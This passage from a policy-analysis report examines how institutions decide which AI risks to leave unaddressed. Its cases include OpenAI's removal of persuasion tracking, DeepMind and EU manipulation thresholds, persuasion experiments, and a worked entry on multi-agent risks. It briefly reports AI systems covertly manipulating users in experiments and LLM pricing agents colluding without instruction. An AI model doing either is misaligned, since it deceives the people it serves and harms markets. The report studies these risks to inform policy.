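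|---|---|---|
| Calculated | Policymakers judge that acting would cost more than it achieves, or that it's too early | Memos, consultation papers, a published explanation, sometimes a date for another look |
| Ideological | Policymakers believe that intervening isn't the state's job | Manifestos, speeches, and the same refusal on unrelated issues |
| Imposed | Someone powerful enough to block action would do so | Failed bills, withdrawn amendments, lobbying records |
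| Reluctant | Policymakers would act but lack the money or a tool that works | Rejected budget requests, appeals for new powers, abandoned pilots |
| Inadvertent | Nobody notices the issue, or those who do think it too minor to pursue | Little or nothing in the body's own files, but warnings from outsiders or action by similar bodies elsewhere |

The type of inaction affects what an analyst can infer about the risk. Calculated inaction reflects a possibly well-informed judgment about the benefits and drawbacks of acting. Reluctant inaction is some evidence that the risk is hard to reduce with current methods. Ideological inaction is much less informative. The 19th-century Dutch prime minister Thorbecke held that government had no role in shaping the arts, and his successors kept to that view. Because their restraint came from Dutch liberalism, it provides hardly any evidence about what Dutch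 artists needed.

Knowing which type an omission belongs to doesn't tell us whether it was warranted, and McConnell and 't Hart see no reason in principle to prefer action to inaction. They also warn that people will dispute the motives for inaction. If a lobby blocks a reform, the inaction looks imposed, but the officials who gave up may also have calculated that the fight wasn't worth it. Even an organization's blind spot can result from a sensible choice about where to look.

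One way to get past these disputes is to compare bodies that responded differently to the same problem, as McConnell and 't Hart recommend. AI persuasion allows such a comparison because OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025, and within months Google DeepMind and the European Union had taken up a closely related risk.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. In the original beta version, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each from low to critical and could release a model only if every grade was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. By April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), its recent models had reached medium on persuasion, the highest grade that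 still allowed a release.

That month, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
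- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could repair it.

OpenAI kept tracking cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks, and added AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear risks and parts of autonomy to "research categories", which don't meet the criteria for tracking but which it thinks need work now. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria and that many need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest through its ban on using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

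OpenAI omitted persuasion deliberately and published an explanation that an analyst can check. But it didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. A risk has to meet all five, so showing that persuasion meets four of them wouldn't refute the decision. OpenAI was more specific about nuclear weapons, citing classified information and the difficulty of getting fissile material. Its wording on persuasion comes closest to citing severity, because the sentence that mentions persuasion also refers to the definition of severe harm.

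That definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. An AI campaign that swung a national election wouldn't qualify unless it also killed thousands of people or severely damaged an economy. Persuasion may have failed OpenAI's test because of how the company defined harm, regardless of the evidence on persuasion. The Delphi panel's severity scale had a similar defect for AI welfare.

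Outsiders disagreed about why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. A less charitable reading is that OpenAI dropped a test that its next model might fail. The medium grades give this reading some support. But OpenAI kept tracking cybersecurity, where the consequences have been inconvenient. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model had reached the framework's highest level. Neither fact reveals the motive for dropping persuasion, but an analyst can test the stated reasons without knowing the motive.

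### Why Google DeepMind and the EU took up manipulation

Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It published the current version, 3.1, in April 2026 without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes rational persuasion as using facts to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Similarly, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes a persuader, who offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from a manipulator, who deceives them.

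Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the manipulation threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to additional harm on a severe scale. The company acknowledges that such harm would develop more slowly than other kinds and that society could defend itself, and it treats both facts as reasons against expensive security for the model's weights. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, the same facts could justify leaving the risk out altogether. The companies may therefore agree about how manipulation does damage and disagree only about how to respond.

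King reports that Google DeepMind also ran nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. Researchers told an AI to manipulate people's investment decisions or their choice of dietary supplements, among other things. The AI was least effective on health, and success on one topic didn't predict success on another, which makes a single general threshold hard to apply. The company calls its threshold exploratory, and the framework gives no figure for "severe scale".

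Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models have to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code includes manipulation because AI could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, often without their noticing, and so undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Under the Code, speed and irreversibility can make a risk more serious, but a risk doesn't need to have either to be included. Harm to democracy also counts in its own right, even if nobody dies or loses money.

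### Manipulation returns in a second OpenAI document

The EU code led OpenAI to address the subject again. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. It also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

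The older framework remains in force. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when announcing the new one, and was still applying the older one to cybersecurity in August. One current OpenAI document therefore excludes persuasion while another includes manipulation.

The new framework's coverage of manipulation is thin, though. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this one. The section on risk tiers has a heading for manipulation but no tiers under it. The document does give a clearer reason for not testing models before release, namely that monitoring their use afterwards may be the better defence against influence operations.

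This reasoning has some merit. An influence operation needs accounts, targets and a way to reach them, and investigators can look for those, while a test before release measures only how well the model argues. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and it has also released open-weight models that anyone can run on private computers.

Scoring these documents for coverage would miss most of this. Both would probably get a 2 on the scale Hung and colleagues used, although one mention explains why OpenAI doesn't track the risk and the other acknowledges that regulators expect it to.

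### The five criteria and the 2026 experiments

Much of the best evidence on persuasion came after OpenAI made its decision in April 2025. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy proposal from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rate the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

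These results bear mainly on whether the risk is *measurable* and *net new*. Researchers can measure persuasive ability well enough to rank AI above champion debaters, although a rating taken right after a conversation is an imperfect proxy for severe harm. The evidence that the capability is new comes from the AI's speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

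OpenAI's criterion takes scale and cost into account, and AI differs greatly from human canvassers on both. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. A million such conversations would cost about £33 million and take more than 230,000 hours. An AI could hold many of them at once for a small fraction of the price.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, which campaigns already buy in bulk. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research had found no such advantage. OpenAI could therefore reasonably have doubted in April 2025 that the risk was net new, though that doubt is much harder to defend now.

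*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot can change people's political views while they use it for their own purposes. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

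This experiment bears on whether the path to harm is *plausible* and whether the harm could be *severe*. A company that tried to change its users' politics by stealth would apparently achieve little. The result is compatible with the findings on debaters, because AI can persuade people who sit through an argument, but few people have to do so outside a paid study. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency had a superhuman persuader that worked in practice, someone should have seen the effects by now. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than the experiment, since covert operations are designed to escape notice.

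A shift of 1 point could still matter if one company caused it everywhere. Among 50 million users of the same chatbot, it would change about 500,000 answers. These would be opinions on one policy, not votes, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies building the most persuasive systems could tilt many political contests at once by deciding what their models argue for. The larger figure is more relevant to fraud, because a scammer's victim does take part in the conversation. None of this comes close to showing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

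The evidence on whether the harm is *irremediable* mostly favours OpenAI. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for conspiracy theories and found that later corrections reversed the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that warning people of a chatbot's persuasive intent made it at least 2 points less persuasive on each of the 60 British policy issues tested.

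But a correction has to arrive in time. If false claims swing a vote in the last week of a campaign, it doesn't help that their effect fades by the following summer. People also may not know that they need correcting. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied to them.

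Persuasion now meets the "net new" criterion much more clearly than it did in 2025, and it is at least partly measurable. No experiment has shown that it is severe in OpenAI's sense, and the case that it's irremediable depends on special circumstances such as an imminent election. OpenAI can therefore still defend the exclusion under its own criteria. It disagrees with the EU mainly about whether damage to democracy should count by itself, which more persuasion experiments won't resolve.

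### Bias in Britain and guardrails in Australia

Two governments also announced omissions in 2025. Britain did so in February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The stated reason was that it should concentrate on the most serious risks, such as AI that helps people build chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that this would leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

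Specializing makes sense for a body with limited staff, so the decision could be sound if somebody else deals with bias. British equality and data protection law applies to biased systems, though AWO had already found it weak on redress. The government would have had a better reason if it had named and funded a body to take over the work. The institute's new remit was also less restrictive than it sounds, because researchers affiliated with it, including Hackenburg and several co-authors, went on to study political persuasion.

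In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until reviews had identified gaps in current law. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose instead to rely on existing laws and sector regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University responded that the plan left critical gaps in accountability and democratic oversight.

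An analyst can check the Australian reason by applying the five-step test of existing law to particular harms. If the law lacks only enforcement, general guardrails may not help, because a regulator without enough inspectors would probably struggle to enforce them too.

### How US courts review inaction

American judges have long had to distinguish agencies that lawfully postpone a decision from those that neglect their duties. They apply different standards depending on whether an agency declines to enforce a rule, refuses to write one, or doesn't answer.

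In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use it had never approved. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court declined to review its decision. The justices reasoned that an agency is better placed than a court to judge whether it would win a case and whether the case is the best use of its staff. They left room for review where Congress has set guidelines for enforcement, and suggested that courts might also review a policy so extreme that the agency is abandoning its statutory responsibilities.

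In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal of a request for a new rule to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency had cited voluntary programmes, international negotiations and scientific uncertainty, among other reasons. The Court reviewed the refusal deferentially but found the reasons inadequate because they didn't answer the question in the statute, which was whether the emissions contribute to dangerous air pollution. The agency could rely on uncertainty only if it was too profound to allow a reasoned judgment, and then it had to say so.

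When an agency doesn't answer, a court can order it to act if it has a legal duty to do so and has delayed unreasonably. Courts usually weigh six factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 appeals court decision known as *TRAC*:

- the time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason";
- a timetable set by Congress can define what is reasonable;
- delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation;
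- the court should consider what more important work the agency would have to put off;
- it should also consider whom the delay harms, and how badly;
- it doesn't need to find bad faith.

In 2017 a federal appeals court applied these factors to lead paint. The EPA had agreed in 2009 to consider stricter standards for lead in homes but still hadn't proposed any, and the court gave it 90 days to do so.

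The same distinctions would apply to AI. Suppose investors worry that similar trading models will all sell at once. If the SEC chose not to pursue one broker, *Heckler* would probably protect its choice. If the agency refused to write a rule because the White House preferred voluntary standards, the investors could cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*. If it had a duty to answer their petition but ignored it for eight years, they could cite *TRAC*.

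A petition is useful to an analyst even if it fails. Federal agencies generally have to give brief grounds when they deny one, so a petition can get a stated reason from an agency that had been silent, as happened when the FEC declined to write rules on election deepfakes. But these doctrines apply only to agencies, so no court can use them to make Congress pass a law or OpenAI track a risk.

### What makes a reason sound

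A sound reason has to be true, but outsiders can check that only if the decision-makers make it possible. They should state the reason in enough detail to identify the judgment behind it. The reason should be testable, so that some possible evidence would count against it. The decision-makers should also say what would reopen the matter, such as a date, a measurement or a type of incident.

| Decision | Stated reason | Evidence that would count against it | What would reopen it |
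|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | It doesn't fit the five criteria | Proof that persuasion meets all five, since OpenAI doesn't say which one it fails | Periodic review or significant new information |
| The UK institute leaves out bias | Other risks are more serious | Signs that bias does comparable harm and that nobody else is dealing with it | Nothing specific |
| Australia drops mandatory guardrails | Existing law and regulators are a sufficient basis | Serious harm that they can't reach | Nothing specific, though the new institute can look for gaps |

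All three decisions have a stated reason, which most omissions lack. They are weakest in the last column. A promise to review a decision "periodically" sets no date, whereas Google DeepMind has to review its framework at least once a year. Even with a date, an organization can hold the review and repeat its old conclusion unless it has said in advance what would change its mind.

An omission with no stated reason may still be warranted, and a reason that meets all three requirements may be false. But the requirements are easy to meet. OpenAI, for example, could say that persuasion fails the severity criterion because covert persuasion has little effect in everyday use. It could promise to reconsider if a field experiment found a covert shift of 5 points or more, or if investigators traced $10 billion in losses to AI-driven fraud. The 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues found would then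 support the exclusion, and critics would know what evidence could overturn it.

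## How a gap analysis could report importance and tractability

A gap analysis that only counts documents has no place to record what an analyst finds when she checks expert ratings, existing law and an institution's stated reasons. Medical reviewers, conservation planners and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar problem, and an AI gap analysis could borrow from each of them.

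### Research gaps and research needs

A systematic review in medicine gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and usually ends by listing what they left unanswered. Robinson, Saldanha and Mckoy (2011) wrote *Frameworks for Determining Research Gaps During Systematic Reviews* for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to make these lists more useful. Under their method, reviewers take each question they couldn't answer and specify the missing evidence by population, treatment, comparison, outcome and setting. They then record why the existing evidence falls short:

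- there is too little of it, or the results are too imprecise;
- the studies are biased;
- the studies disagree, or there are too few to tell whether they would;
- the studies measured the wrong thing, for instance by following patients for too short a time.

This produces a *research gap*. It becomes a *research need* only if the missing evidence prevents patients, doctors or policymakers from making a decision. Reviewers consult these groups to find out. A gap isn't a need if, for example, no doctor would change a treatment whatever a new trial found.

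By this standard, a good description of a gap in the coverage of multi-agent risks would name the companies involved, the rule they lack, the law that applies to them now and the harm that might result, rather than just stating that few documents mention these risks. For example, it might report that no federal rule requires retailers to keep records of how their pricing agents respond to competitors' agents. An analyst could then ask antitrust officials whether such records would change which cases they bring.

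### Ranking projects instead of species

Conservation agencies often ranked species by how endangered or how valued they were. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*, proposed ranking projects instead. Planners first agree on an objective, list the species and give each a weight, W. They then design a project to secure each species and estimate three things:

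- its cost, C;
- its benefit, B, which is how much the project would raise the species' chance of survival if it worked;
- the probability, S, that it would work.

They rank the projects by W × B × S / C and fund them in order until the money runs out.

Suppose a project for a parrot has W = 3, B = 0.5 and S = 0.4, and costs $2 million. A project for a snail has W = 1, B = 0.4 and S = 0.9, and costs $300,000. The parrot project scores 0.3 per million dollars and the snail project scores 1.2, so the snail ranks first even though the planners value the parrot three times as much.

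Joseph and colleagues tested the method on 32 threatened species in New Zealand. When they ranked species by threat or by value alone, the same budget covered fewer species. Their formula funded 16 projects when every species had equal weight, but only 11 when they weighted species by value. Which weighting to use depends on whether people would rather save more species or the ones they value most.

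To apply the method to AI, an analyst has to specify a project with a cost and a chance of success, such as a $3 million programme to test pricing agents, rather than a topic such as "multi-agent risks".

### When the EPA compared its risks with its work

The EPA did something very close to a gap analysis in *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and harm to welfare, such as damage to crops and buildings. They assumed that existing controls would stay in place, so they were ranking the danger that remained. Then they compared the results with the agency's priorities.

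Indoor radon, indoor air pollution, ozone depletion and global warming posed relatively high risks but received little EPA effort. Hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks showed the opposite pattern. Overall, the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates.

The EPA didn't treat every mismatch as a mistake. Some problems posed little remaining risk because the agency had worked hard on them, and cutting that work could have brought the danger back. Some high-risk problems were partly another agency's responsibility. Workers' exposure to chemicals, for example, falls largely to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

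The exercise deliberately left out how easily each problem could be controlled and at what cost. Critics thought this made it a poor basis for setting priorities. In *Worst Things First?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994), a collection of papers on the dispute, Nicholas Ashford argued for starting with opportunities for technological change instead of a list of dangers. Radon and global warming, for example, both ranked as high risks that received little effort, but a homeowner can test for radon and vent it from under the house, while no single country can stop global warming. The EPA's own Science Advisory Board moved towards the critics' view in *Reducing Risk* (1990), which advised the agency to target the best opportunities for reducing risk.

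Gap analyses that compare coverage with expert severity ratings repeat the EPA's exercise, including its main omission.

### A report entry for an uncovered risk

The three methods suggest an entry with seven fields.

| Field | What the analyst records |
|---|---|
| Scope | Who causes the harm, who suffers it, and in which sector |
| Coverage | How many documents mention the risk, how many do so in detail, and which kinds of document she searched |
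| Severity | The estimate, its uncertainty, the kinds of harm it includes, and whether it assumes existing protection |
| Available measures | Specific proposals, with their cost, likely effect and chance of success |
| Existing protection | General laws and safeguards, and the step at which any of them fails |
| Recorded reasons | Whether officials considered the risk, and whether evidence could test their reasons |
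| Verdict | Genuine neglect, justified deprioritization or undetermined, with a date and the next inquiry |

To conclude *genuine neglect*, the analyst needs evidence that the risk is serious, that existing protection fails at an identifiable step, and that at least one measure would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. *Justified deprioritization* requires less evidence, because one good reason, such as existing protection that works, can be enough. If she can establish neither, the verdict is *undetermined*.

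She can use the recorded reasons to find evidence she lacks and to help work out what would change the officials' minds, but those reasons don't settle the verdict.

The analyst should also distinguish "nobody has looked" from "someone looked and found nothing", because both might appear as a blank or a zero but only the second is evidence. When a verdict is undetermined, the entry should name the missing fact that would do most to settle it. Otherwise, readers will take "undetermined" to mean "unimportant".

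Institutions often publish too little for an analyst to fill in the field on measures. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some action against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to show which risk it addressed. The researchers recommend asking companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one. A government could ask the same of its own agencies.

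### What multiplication hides

A catalogue would be easier to sort if each entry ended with a single number. Suppose an analyst rates three risks from 1 to 5 on each factor and multiplies the ratings.

| | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Product | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 | Look for better remedies |
| Risk B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | Adopt the cheap fix |
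| Risk C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 | Find out whether anyone has tried to reduce it |

The products are equal, but the risks need different work. The product also hides missing evidence. If nobody had studied the tractability of risk A and the analyst filled the blank with a middling 3, that guess would raise the risk's score to 45 and put it at the top of the list.

A rating of 4 for importance also needn't mean twice as much harm as a 2, so it's unclear what the product of such ratings measures. 80,000 Hours avoids this by tying its points to dollars or to the share of a problem solved.

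Engineers had the same difficulty with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for finding weak points in a design. They rated each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the ratings. A rare fault that could kill a driver (10 × 2 × 3) then scored the same as a common annoyance (3 × 5 × 4). In 2019 the joint *FMEA Handbook* of the US and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA replaced this score with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ratings and puts the most emphasis on severity.

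Hung and colleagues' sector scores show how much a ranking can depend on the formula. They square the divergences, average them and take the square root, so a sector with a divergence of 0.8 on half the risks and 0.2 on the other half scores 0.58, while a sector with 0.5 on every risk has the same average divergence but scores 0.5. No document mentions AI welfare, so each sector's full vulnerability rating for that risk counts as a divergence, which raises every sector's score. When the formula includes depth as well as breadth, the information and national security sectors look less adequately covered than they do on breadth alone. Hung and colleagues also publish the divergence for each pair of sector and risk, along with versions that exclude AI welfare, so a reader can see what drives a score.

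The company study made three separate comparisons. Companies in sectors that experts considered more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it. But the risks that companies acknowledged most weren't the ones experts rated most severe (rank correlation -0.16, 95% interval -0.54 to 0.28). Companies with more responsibility for a risk weren't more likely to acknowledge it either. For example, 85% of the general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI systems might pursue goals of their own. A single index of how well companies' concerns match experts' would have combined one encouraging result with two discouraging ones.

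Showing two measures together helps only if they provide different information. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* plots each risk's expected severity against the likelihood of significant harm. Both measures come from the same answers, so they will mostly rise together. Readers would learn more from a plot that replaced one of them with coverage or existing protection.

Separate columns let an advocate sort the table by whichever one favours her cause. A government deciding what to fund also has to weigh the columns against each other. Multiplying them makes sense if the options are specific projects, because their costs are in dollars and their chances of success are probabilities. A gap analysis could therefore use separate columns for the catalogue and calculate a score only for costed proposals, with the inputs printed beside it.

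### Filling in the entry for multi-agent risks

Multi-agent risks are a good test because they have so little coverage.

| Field | Entry for multi-agent risks |
|---|---|
| Scope | Miscoordination, conflict and collusion between AI agents, which need separate entries |
| Coverage | 9 of 684 federal documents, 1 of them in detail; 1 of the 100 largest companies |
| Severity | Mean of at most 3.44 out of 5 without new measures; a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 with them |
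| Available measures | Joint testing of agents, authentication, liability rules; size of effect unknown |
| Existing protection | Partial for trading and price-fixing, unchecked for most other cases |
| Recorded reasons | None in the federal documents |
| Verdict | Undetermined |

*Scope.* *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents with compatible goals fail to work together, as when two delivery systems keep blocking the same road. In *conflict*, agents' goals clash, as when purchasing agents for rival hospitals bid up a scarce medicine. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. The report also describes seven factors that make these failures more likely, including agents having different information.

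There is some experimental evidence for collusion between AI agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pricing agents in a simulated market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. A simulation can't show how often this happens in real markets, but it shows that the mechanism can work.

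*Coverage.* The one company that acknowledged the risk was in the information sector. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 0.1% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge it, with an interval reaching 2.8%. But a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, so silence in public documents is weak evidence about what companies do internally.

*Severity.* Experts in the Delphi study didn't place multi-agent risks among the five most severe, the lowest of which averaged 3.44. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from multi-agent risks is between 5% and 10%, since every risk kept at least a 5% chance and only five others stayed above 10%. Hung and colleagues add that experts agreed that several sectors are highly vulnerable to multi-agent risks.

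The experts' comments show why one average isn't enough. In excerpts that Saeri and colleagues published, one expert called multi-agent systems a catalyst for other risks more than a risk in themselves. If so, rows such as cyberattacks already include much of the harm, and a separate row for multi-agent systems would count it twice. Another expert feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off, and compared releasing them to introducing an invasive species. On this view, the harm would be hard to reverse, which weakens the case for waiting.

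*Available measures.* Hammond and colleagues recommend working out who is legally liable for harm that no single system causes, and learning from the regulation of financial markets, where many automated systems already interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced their findings, says AI safety research needs to extend beyond single systems. One Delphi participant suggested that companies carrying messages between agents could require authentication for sensitive requests.

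Some guidance exists for organizations that run their own groups of agents. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, and recommends testing them in stages that gradually increase the possible damage. A retailer could do this with the agents in its own warehouses, but it would have much more trouble testing how its pricing agent behaves with a competitor's, because it controls only one of them. None of this work estimates how much harm a given measure would prevent, so the analyst can list remedies but can't yet rate tractability.

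*Existing protection.* Trading halts offer some protection in financial markets. Antitrust law prohibits agreements to fix prices but generally allows firms to match each other's prices independently, so it may not apply to two agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating. Protection would then fail at the first of the five steps, which is whether the law applies. Miscoordination and conflict would need their own checks, probably under product liability and contract law.

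The evidence doesn't firmly establish either that the risk is neglected or that it is rightly deprioritized. The severity ratings are too high to dismiss the risk as minor, but nobody has shown that a particular measure would work or that existing protection is inadequate across the three kinds of failure.

A composite score would have made the answer look much more certain. Dividing the 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe by nine documents, and the 12% for dangerous capabilities by 123, makes multi-agent risks look about 6 to 11 times as promising if the two are equally tractable. As with power centralization, almost all of that lead comes from the document counts. The calculation leaves out the blank fields on measures and protection, and filling them in could easily reverse the lead.

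### The cheapest inquiry that could change the verdict

An analyst with limited time should compare what each inquiry would cost with what it could settle. The times below are rough guesses.

| What is missing | How to find out | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| What the nine documents require | Read them and check which are in force | A day |
| Whether the law reaches collusion between agents | Apply the five-step test to one pair of pricing agents | One or two weeks |
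| Whether officials considered the risk | Search hearings and consultations, then ask the agencies | A few weeks |
| How much effort exists outside the documents | Count the researchers and staff working on it | A month |
| Whether a safeguard works | Run agents in a simulated market with and without it | Several months |

Reading the nine documents takes the least work and is worth doing, but it improves only the coverage field, which is already the best-known part of the entry. Among the inquiries that could change a verdict, the legal check on pricing agents takes the least work. If antitrust law covers these agents and officials can detect violations, the lack of an AI-specific rule on collusion may be justified. If the law doesn't cover them, the analyst still can't call the omission genuine neglect, because she doesn't know how much harm the agents do or whether a new rule would help,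 but she would have a good reason to run the simulation.

Splitting the "multi-agent risks" row into its three failures makes this possible. A lawyer could settle the question for collusion in two weeks but not for the whole row, and the three failures may well get different verdicts.

The entry also needs an early review date. Hung and colleagues note that fewer than 100 days separated the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so an analyst who reviews the verdict once a year could miss several generations of agents.

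### Who should supply the judgments

No single group can complete every field well. Researchers can count documents, and risk specialists can estimate severity, preferably with forecasters who have a good track record. Engineers and inspectors know more about whether a measure would work in practice. Lawyers can say which statutes apply, but people who have tried to complain or sue know whether those statutes help.

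Expert panels tend to leave out this last group. In the Delphi study, experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but the panelists were specialists, and 79% came from Europe or North America. A gap analysis could ask tenants, borrowers or small suppliers about the AI agents they deal with, just as medical reviewers consult patients before deciding which research gaps matter.

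Institutions should have a chance to correct their own entries, because they may have unpublished measures or reasons. Most won't respond. The company study invited corrections from 173 companies by email, and 16 responded. An entry should note when an institution didn't reply, but shouldn't treat its silence as agreement.

The entry should also name whoever paid for the work, so that readers can weigh the funder's possible influence. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both the Delphi study and the company study and reviewed their designs, and finance is one of the sectors the studies assess. The researchers state that the bank had no influence on the data or analysis.

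Better evidence will settle some disagreements but not others. Saeri and colleagues describe disputes over who is vulnerable to a risk as largely empirical and disputes over who is responsible as largely normative. Their example is whether companies that supply computing power or data should answer for multi-agent risks. Two experts could agree on every fact about a failure and still disagree about who is responsible, because one blames only the company closest to the harm and the other also blames everyone who made it possible. An entry can label such a disagreement as one about values and give both positions, so that nobody commissions another survey to resolve it.

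Severity ratings also contain value judgments that are harder to notice. The scale used by Saeri and colleagues, for example, equates permanent authoritarian rule with a million deaths, but they acknowledge that the figure might be closer to 100 million. The EPA avoided such conversions by keeping four separate rankings. If a decision-maker needs a combined ranking, an analyst can calculate it under several sets of weights, as Joseph and colleagues did. A risk that ranks highly under all of them is a fairly safe priority. If a risk moves from third to twentieth as the weights change, its priority depends on a moral choice that the decision-maker should make openly.

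AI welfare would move further than most. One Delphi participant was more than 99.999% sure that it is not a risk, but thought that if this was wrong, the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. Another listed the neglect of AI welfare among their top three concerns. An average of their ratings would describe neither view. The entry could instead give one severity estimate if AI systems can suffer and another if they can't, with the range of probabilities that experts assign to each. A legislator who then set the subject aside would know which assumption she was relying on.
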